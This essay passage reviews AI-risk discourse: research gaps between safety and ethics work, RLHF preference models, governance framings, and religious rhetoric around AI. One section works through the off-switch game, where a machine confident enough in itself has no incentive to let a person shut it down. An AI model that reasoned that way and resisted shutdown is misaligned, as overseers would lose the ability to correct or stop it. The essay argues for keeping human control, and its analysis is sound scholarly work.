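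A company could leave discrimination out of its framework for a reason unrelated to transhumanism. The frameworks mostly cover abilities that could make a model dangerous to release at all, while discrimination usually depends on how an employer or landlord uses the model. Existing law also already forbids much of it. A company can still include it, as NVIDIA did.

Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers accepted by ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025 to see whether research has the same gaps. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into safety, ethics, reliability and everything else, then used another version of the model to code the safety and ethics papers in detail. They repeated a sample of this work with a model from a different developer, and one of them judged the cases where the results differed.

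| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 | 318 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| Total, 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 | 4,226 |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Name Black communities | 0 papers | 77 papers |

Some of these contrasts follow largely from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harms to people and groups, so ethics papers were bound to mention such harms more often. They don't count catastrophic risk alone as a harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could score zero. They also classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless the main concern is frontier safety. They acknowledge this last problem and offer three checks that they consider independent of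 the labels. One of them, how often safety papers mention race, isn't fully independent, because the sorting has already removed many papers on race from the safety category.

The evidence on vocabulary is stronger. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others found that safety measures caused racial harm. For example, toxic-language filters and alignment training can put speakers of African American English at a disadvantage. Calling this harm an "ethics" problem makes it easier for the engineers who built the safety measures to miss it.

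Safety research didn't reduce the amount of work on race, however. The number of papers on race in the ethics group rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, and their share of the group stayed between 5% and 7%. Safety research grew much faster, mostly at technical conferences, where papers on race are rare.

The study's results also count against the view that belief in the apocalypse dictates what safety researchers do. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Nearly three quarters were about the inner workings of models, attacks on them, and alignment training, all of which are useful to companies that sell chatbots. The count excludes workshops, preprints and companies' own reports, where work on catastrophic risk may be more common.

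Silva and Oduro therefore have good evidence of a gap between two bodies of research, but not of its cause. They cite Gebru and Torres for the explanation and did not ask any researchers what they believe. Someone could test this explanation by checking whether safety researchers who accept longtermism pay less attention to race than those who don't.

### Is human feedback just noise?

One common training method seems to build a low opinion of human beings into the mathematics. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. Developers use the choices to train a second model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the first model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

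P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores the answers deserve according to what the person really wants, and β measures how reliably the person's choices follow those scores. If A deserves one point more than B, a person with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time, and a person with β = 3 picks A 95% of the time. With β = 0, the person picks each answer half the time. In an influential 2017 paper, Paul Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

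Correcting for raters' mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button when tired, does not in itself imply the flawed-system view of the human being as a faulty sensor, though the two look alike. The method corrects the estimate of what raters want without trying to change them, and it is judged by how well it matches their own wishes. Chess federations use essentially the same formula to rate players. When a weaker player beats a stronger one, the formula treats the result as uncertain evidence of skill, and nobody takes this as an insult to either player.

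Developers run into trouble when they treat disagreement as error. Suppose 60% of raters strongly prefer blunt medical advice and 40% strongly prefer gentle advice. A single scoring model would rate blunt advice slightly higher, by about 0.4 points if β = 1, as if everyone slightly preferred it. Training could then make the chatbot blunt with everybody. The scores would reflect a preference that no rater holds, even though no rater made a mistake. Collecting more ratings would not fix this, nor would it correct a prejudice that most raters share. Such a prejudice can lead a filter to mark a dialect as offensive. Developers can reduce the problem of disagreement by modelling groups separately or by letting users choose.

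A related theoretical paper comes closer to ranking people below machines. In "The Off-Switch Game" (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine whose goal is to do what a person wants should let that person switch it off. Suppose an action is worth either +10 or −10 to the person, and the machine estimates a 60% chance that it is good. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the machine lets the person decide, and the person judges correctly 80% of the time, the average rises to 4, so the machine should defer. If the machine is 95% sure, acting is worth 9 and deferring only 7.5. In this simple case, the machine should defer only when the person's chance of judging correctly is higher than the machine's estimate that the action is good.

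A machine that is uncertain about what people want has an incentive to defer to them, but a low estimate of their reliability removes that incentive. The estimate may be accurate, but the machine's confidence may be mistaken, and much of that confidence would come from the same unreliable feedback. A developer who lets this calculation decide who has the last word has gone beyond statistics and made people's authority depend on their performance. It is safer to keep the off switch out of the calculation, so that people can stop the machine even when it computes a high probability that they are wrong.

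## Effects on AI governance

Governments have to write rules for AI before they know what it will become, so they rely on someone's picture of the future. In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study the politics of science, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for such a picture when it has gained public standing. Jasanoff later defined it as a vision of a desirable future, to be reached through science and technology, that people share, perform in public and build into institutions. A national AI strategy with a budget might qualify, unlike one engineer's private hope of uploading their mind to a computer.

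Jasanoff and Kim's original example was nuclear power. American officials mostly presented it as a danger that a responsible government had to contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a means of national development. Both countries built reactors, but they had different ideas of what the state should do about them.

The definition fits hopes for AI more easily than fears, because nobody in government wants extinction. A warning can still belong to an imaginary if it also describes the institutions that would keep people safe.

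A framing could change policy in four ways:

- Setting the agenda: ministers hold a summit about one kind of risk, and other risks get less of their time.
- Giving authority to certain experts: a government that fears an uncontrollable machine will consult AI researchers, and one that fears unfair benefit decisions will consult welfare lawyers.
- Discrediting opponents: an official who has heard that a group is a cult may not read its proposals.
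- Making alternatives hard to imagine: if everyone assumes that AGI is coming anyway, they argue about who should build it first and forget to ask whether anyone should.

These effects can be good or bad. If a danger is real, a framing that gets it onto the agenda has been useful.

### What manifestos can and can't show

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three groups, using one manifesto for each: people who warn of extinction, accelerationists, and critics of present harms. It examines what future each manifesto describes, whom it favours, what its writers expect of science, and how much they think people can still change.

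| | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Problem* | Andreessen, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments stop it | Growth leads to abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Who should act | Governments, together | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities affected |
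| Science | Could create an agent that nobody controls | Solves every material problem | Is political, and should follow people's needs |
| The remedy | An international "off switch" | Freedom to build | Shared power and a right to refuse harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three manifestos are deterministic, because each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy. This use of the word is too broad, since it would make every practical warning deterministic, including a doctor's warning that a patient will have a heart attack unless he stops smoking. It is fairer to say that each manifesto offers only one remedy.

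They then look for the same thinking in policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed reporting duties on developers who used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Oldenburg and Papyshev think this threshold reflects an assumption that more computing power means more danger. But regulators also like thresholds based on computing power because a developer can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do, and someone with no view about extinction could choose one for that reason.

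One proposal is for governments to keep systematic records of the harm AI does, try out rules on a small scale, and revise them. This would work very well for biased hiring software but badly for the risk of extinction, since nobody could revise the rules afterwards. The proposal only partly answers this objection.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI is the subject of "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date. Almost nothing in the present can disprove such a promise, so investors stay interested, whereas ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine uncertainties that sustain deep hype. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its effects on governance, the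 economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. According to the paper, deep hype makes private companies look like the natural guardians of the future and makes democratic oversight look obsolete.

Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define AGI in their contract as a system that could earn at least $100 billion in profits. This definition is useful to investors, but a regulator can learn almost nothing from it about what the system can do.

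The theory is hard to disprove, however, because Belsunces Gonçalves treats promises and warnings, near and distant dates, and calls for and against regulation all as forms of deep hype. Some of the forecasts quoted are also quite checkable, such as Shane Legg's 2011 estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. The paper also misdates the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI training, placing it six days after Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023. The letter came out in March, almost eight weeks before the testimony. This error matters because the paper's argument about how industry statements set off a political reaction depends on the order of events.

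Neither paper shows that a framing caused a policy. When a law and a manifesto use the same words, the legislators may have read the manifesto, both texts may have borrowed from the news, or officials may have chosen fashionable words for something they already wanted to do. Barkett's comparison of essays by Altman and Amodei has the same limitation. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

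Oldenburg and Papyshev mention a study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the proposed EU AI Act, which found that companies, campaigners and others understood AI very differently. A researcher could compare such responses with later versions of the law to see whose wording survived. It would also help to find a government that heard the same warnings but responded differently.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

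In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already doing harm. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but it doesn't meet the complaint that the discussion uses up attention other problems need. The complaint can be set out in three steps:

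1. Talk of extinction draws attention to extinction.
2. Attention is limited, so whatever extinction gains, present harms lose.
3. Therefore talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms.

The second step is doubtful. Attention is limited, but the extra attention to extinction could come from topics unrelated to AI, such as tax policy or football. Warnings about AI could also make people more curious about everything else that AI does.

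Another version of the complaint is that frightening talk makes AI look powerful, which attracts investment, and that the excitement hides present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development then made people worry about extinction. It accepts that technology executives who oppose regulation and recommend self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but executives can do that without mentioning extinction.

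The best test of how such talk affects ordinary people is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across groups.

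Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed the average rating. A dagger marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
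|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction, but did not generally lower their ratings of immediate harm, as would be expected if the headlines had distracted them. Six of the seven ratings rose slightly or hardly moved, and one fell. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment did not replicate this difference. Its figures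 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a small distracting effect is still possible but a large one is unlikely.

Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

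The experiments did not test whether coverage of extinction could distract people by displacing other stories. A newspaper that runs five stories about extinction has less room for one about a faulty benefits algorithm, but the experiments only compared people who read articles about extinction with people who read nothing. Participants could also rate every danger highly, because they did not have to choose between them. A harder test would give them £100 to divide among several AI problems.

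### Officials' attention and money

Even if the public can worry about many risks at once, a minister has limited time and money and may have to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats Hoes and Gilardi's survey result as evidence against distraction in individuals only, and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites the opposite view, from Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, that influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

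In the United States, concern about extinction from AI rose sharply in the spring of 2023, but it does not seem to have crowded out all other concerns. President Biden's executive order that October dealt with dangerous models as well as discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

In the European Union's AI Act, too, the wish to be competitive has threatened protections against present harms more than the fear of extinction has. The European Commission's 2021 proposal concentrated on uses such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for the most powerful general models and kept the rules on hiring and credit. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules by up to sixteen months, citing missing technical standards and the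 burden on businesses.

There is better evidence for the distraction claim in Britain. At the government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk covered subjects connected with catastrophe, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness together. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to problems like bias. The government also gave its new AI taskforce £100 million in 2023, but announced only £10 million the following February to prepare existing regulators for AI. The comparison isn't quite fair because those regulators already had budgets, but it does show where the new money went.

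Oldenburg and Papyshev describe the institute that grew out of the taskforce as balanced, with work on both bias and catastrophe. But in February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. By then ministers were talking more about crime and national security than about extinction, so the change does not fit the theory well that prophets of doom had captured British policy.

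Charitable funding is easier to follow. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after the surge of concern about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Foundations might have given even more without the talk of extinction, or they might have given less, since some donors may have wanted to counterbalance it.

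The biggest shift in Washington reduced attention to both kinds of harm. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". His reasons were economic growth and competition with China.

### Ian Hogarth and "God-like AI"

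Ian Hogarth is the clearest case of someone who used religious language about AI and soon afterwards gained power over AI policy, in his case through the British taskforce. On 13 April 2023 the *Financial Times* published his essay "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". Hogarth, who had invested in dozens of AI companies, wrote "God-like AI" because he thought the abbreviation AGI was too bland for a machine that could develop by itself and transform the world around it. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes his warning that such AI could lead to the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race". Hogarth wanted governments to restrict the riskiest research to a highly secure facility.

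In June the government appointed Hogarth to chair the taskforce. His essay does not seem to have created the policy, since the government had announced the taskforce in March, before the essay appeared. When it set the budget in late April, the government wanted to build up British AI and encourage businesses to use AI, as well as to make it safe. Between then and Hogarth's appointment, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

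The essay can't explain why the taskforce was created, but it may help explain why Hogarth led it and why its work moved towards safety. Even this is uncertain, because he had co-written a widely read annual report on AI since 2018, which would have counted in his favour even with officials who disliked his religious framing of AI. Minutes of the discussions about his appointment, or interviews with the officials involved, could settle how much the essay mattered.

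The religious vocabulary had little visible effect on the taskforce's work. Hogarth recruited researchers to test AI models for abilities such as helping with cyberattacks, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Someone who finds the phrase "God-like AI" ridiculous can still use the test results. The framing probably had more influence on which tests the staff ran first, since a team worried about a machine beyond human control will test for hacking before it tests for unfair mortgage decisions.

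### Peter Thiel and the Antichrist

Hogarth used a religious word to argue for slowing down, but Peter Thiel, who is a Christian, has used the story of the Antichrist to argue against it. In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power before the end of the world. Thiel gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and recordings reached the press. He suggested that the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples of the type.

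His argument can be stated without the Antichrist:

1. People are increasingly afraid that technology will destroy the world.
2. Only a world government could reliably stop dangerous research.
3. A government with that much power would be a tyranny, and nobody outside it could help to overthrow it.
4. So people who spread fear of technology are preparing the way for tyranny.

The danger in the third step is real, and many people who worry about existential risk agree. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definitions. Thiel can also point to proposals that ought to make people uneasy. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considered whether some inventions might be so easy to misuse that only constant surveillance of everyone could prevent disaster. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb a data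 centre that broke an international ban.

The second step is much weaker. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear plants in countries that keep their own governments, courts and armies. The system has failed in places, most obviously in North Korea, but it hasn't produced a world state. Training the largest AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so inspectors could watch a limited number of sites without monitoring personal computers. If future methods need far less computing power, such limited inspection will be harder and Thiel's worry will be more plausible.

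Thiel's biblical story also affects how listeners judge the people he names. Someone who campaigns for a treaty can simply be wrong about it. But if listeners believe the campaigner is a forerunner of the Antichrist, who is dangerous because he sounds reasonable, then the better his arguments are, the more suspicious they should be. The resemblance Thiel sees between safety campaigners and a figure from prophecy proves no more than the resemblance between AI warnings and the Book of Revelation.

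It is hard to show that the lectures changed any policy. Thiel has close links to Vance, who once worked for his investment firm and received about $15 million from him for his 2022 Senate campaign. But Vance's speech in Paris came seven months before the lectures. Vance could have heard similar ideas that Thiel had expressed earlier, but he could also have learned to dislike regulation from many other people in venture capital.

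### The encyclical and the question of who decides

Vance is a Catholic, and in May 2026 his church took a very different position from that of his former employer, Peter Thiel. One article about the conflict was titled *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* (2026). In paragraphs 107 to 110 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo discusses who decides what values AI systems follow and what it would mean to "disarm" AI.

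Leo's call to disarm AI covers competition as well as weapons. MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Warns Against Big Government Control Over AI* (2026) quotes the passage, in which he wants AI freed from "the mentality of 'armed' competition", including economic competition. He describes a race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets, driven by the wish for geopolitical or commercial dominance. *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley* (DiResta, Hale and Patja, 2026) presents the encyclical as opposed to centralised power, not technology. That reading makes sense of both demands, because a company that wins the race will also decide, for very many people, how an AI should answer a question about abortion or war.

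Leo also asks lawmakers for "adequate regulatory tools", according to *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill* (Flores, 2026). The word "adequate" leaves them a lot to decide, since a licence for large models, a law on children's chatbots and a treaty between the United States and China could all count. Each would deal with a different part of his complaint.

Anthropic's response went furthest towards agreement. At the presentation, Olah said that people who think computer scientists are the best people to handle AI "are mistaken". He left the engineering to them but said that what character to give an AI is a question for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large. Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*, adds that Dario Amodei has called AI companies themselves "the next tier of risk" and thinks that leaders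 like him should not decide the technology's future. These are striking admissions from a company, but Anthropic still writes the principles it trains its models to follow, and it can consult bishops while keeping the final say. It would give up much more control if it let an outside body veto changes to those principles.

Others in the industry were less receptive. The New York Times' *At the Epicenter of A.I., Pope Leo's Warnings Are Dismissed* (2026) reports that AI enthusiasts in Silicon Valley were pursuing their own spirituality through technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, told The Verge (2026) that he was glad Leo's encyclical criticised AI companies but thought it should be more critical. Taylor Black, a Microsoft executive who also directs an AI institute at the Catholic University of America, said in PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*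 (2026) that people who work with the newest tools find themselves asking what it means to be human.

American officials responded differently to the encyclical. Vice President Vance called it "profound" but admitted that he hadn't read all of it, according to the National Catholic Register's *Vice President Vance* (2026). AFP's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* (2026) mentions both his praise and his close ties to the technology industry. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, was dismissive, telling Fox News that he hadn't realised a pope's job included "tech editorializing", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Reignites Feud With the Pope*.

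The case that the encyclical influenced policy rests mainly on an executive order. On 21 May, four days before the encyclical came out, Trump postponed signing an order on AI because he thought too much regulation could slow American companies in the race with China. The investor David Sacks, whom Trump had chosen as his AI adviser in 2024, was reportedly one of its leading opponents. Trump then signed an order within days of the encyclical. Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent* presents this reversal and a speech in which Vance quoted the encyclical to Air Force cadets as signs that Leo was changing Washington.

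Christopher Hale, who writes that newsletter, admires the pope, and his only evidence for the link with the order is the timing. Officials had drafted an order before the encyclical appeared, so Leo is very unlikely to have inspired it, though he may have made it more awkward for Trump not to sign. Lobbying by companies or advisers would explain Trump's change of mind just as well. Vance's speech is better evidence that the encyclical had reached the White House, but quoting the pope does not show that the administration did what he asked.

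Influence on Congress and the states may be slower and easier to trace. Flores reports that Catholic policy experts see the encyclical entering discussions of children's online safety and worker protection. McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, reports that Gates and a member of Congress from Silicon Valley had endorsed it too by September. Many legislators already cared about children and jobs, so endorsements don't show that the encyclical changed their minds. A bill that gave outsiders a say over the values of AI models would be better evidence, because few politicians were asking for that before the encyclical.

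In these cases, a person's use of religious language about AI doesn't help much in predicting which laws they would support. Hogarth wanted governments to slow AI down, Thiel fears the governments that might do so, and Leo wants governments to protect people from the companies and from each other.

### "Cult" and "doomer"

People in these disputes also use religious words to describe their opponents. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen wrote that concern about AI risk had "developed into a cult". He divided those who want regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to make money from the rules. The terms come from an economist's account of why preachers and illegal distillers both supported bans on selling alcohol. The distinction is useful, since large companies sometimes welcome rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. But Andreessen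 used it to dismiss the Baptists for their faith and the bootleggers for their greed, which leaves no one whose warning he would have to take seriously.

Critics on the other side of politics have made similar remarks. *Big bang, low bar* cites a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics said that claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research". They complained that students at elite universities had become fixated on one hypothetical catastrophe and were neglecting others. Accelerationists have faced similar criticism. *The Information*, a technology news site, put the words "It's a Cult" in the headline of a 2023 article about effective accelerationism.

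"Doomer" usually means anyone who expects AI to turn out badly, and some of those people jokingly use it about themselves. As a political label it has no fixed boundary. *Does JD Vance Have to Choose Between Pope Leo and Peter Thiel?* uses it for people who want to stop AI development altogether, and describes Anthropic as trying to occupy the middle ground between them and the accelerationists. Sacks has attacked "doomer" narratives, and in October 2025 he accused Anthropic, which was then building some of the most powerful models in the world, of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". If the label can cover both Anthropic and the people who want to shut it down, it doesn't help officials understand what either is proposing.

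The accusation that a group is a cult can at least be checked. It implies that members obey a leader, face serious consequences for leaving, and hear little from outsiders. An investigator could find some of this in particular groups that have formed around AI. That would be a reason to discount what their members agree on, but not a similar conclusion that a computer scientist in Montreal reached alone.

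Nobody seems to have measured whether such labels change what officials do, though it would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give legislative staff the same two-page proposal for testing AI models, tell half that it came from "AI doomers" and the other half "AI researchers", and ask whether they would pass it on.

### How far the concern extends

Concern about AI is too widespread to be confined to a small cult. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both Republicans and Democrats, said that AI was developing too fast, while only 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That would be more than 190 million people. Even on a generous count, those who have ever attended a rationalist or effective altruist meeting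 are a tiny fraction of that number. Our World in Data compared five surveys in November, and in all five more Americans were negative about AI than positive.

Americans' attitudes toward AI are not typical of the world. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries in 2026 and found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. A theory that traces fear of AI to Christian ideas about the end of the world would not easily explain why Latin America, which is overwhelmingly Christian, is among the more hopeful regions.

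These figures show how many people are worried but not why. Someone may say that AI is moving too fast because of a new data centre down the road, or a daughter who can't find her first office job. The question about survival is more specific, but it mentions the danger and then asks whether people are concerned, which makes it easy to say yes. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments consistently thought the immediate harms more likely than a threat to survival. The polls also don't show where the worry came from. A small group of writers may have described the danger first, but most people who now share their concern may never have heard of them.

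The polls also show how loosely public opinion and policy are connected. The Verge reports that six in ten American adults feel they have little or no control over how AI is used in their lives. Majorities in both parties want AI to slow down, while the federal government has spent most of the past two years trying to speed it up.
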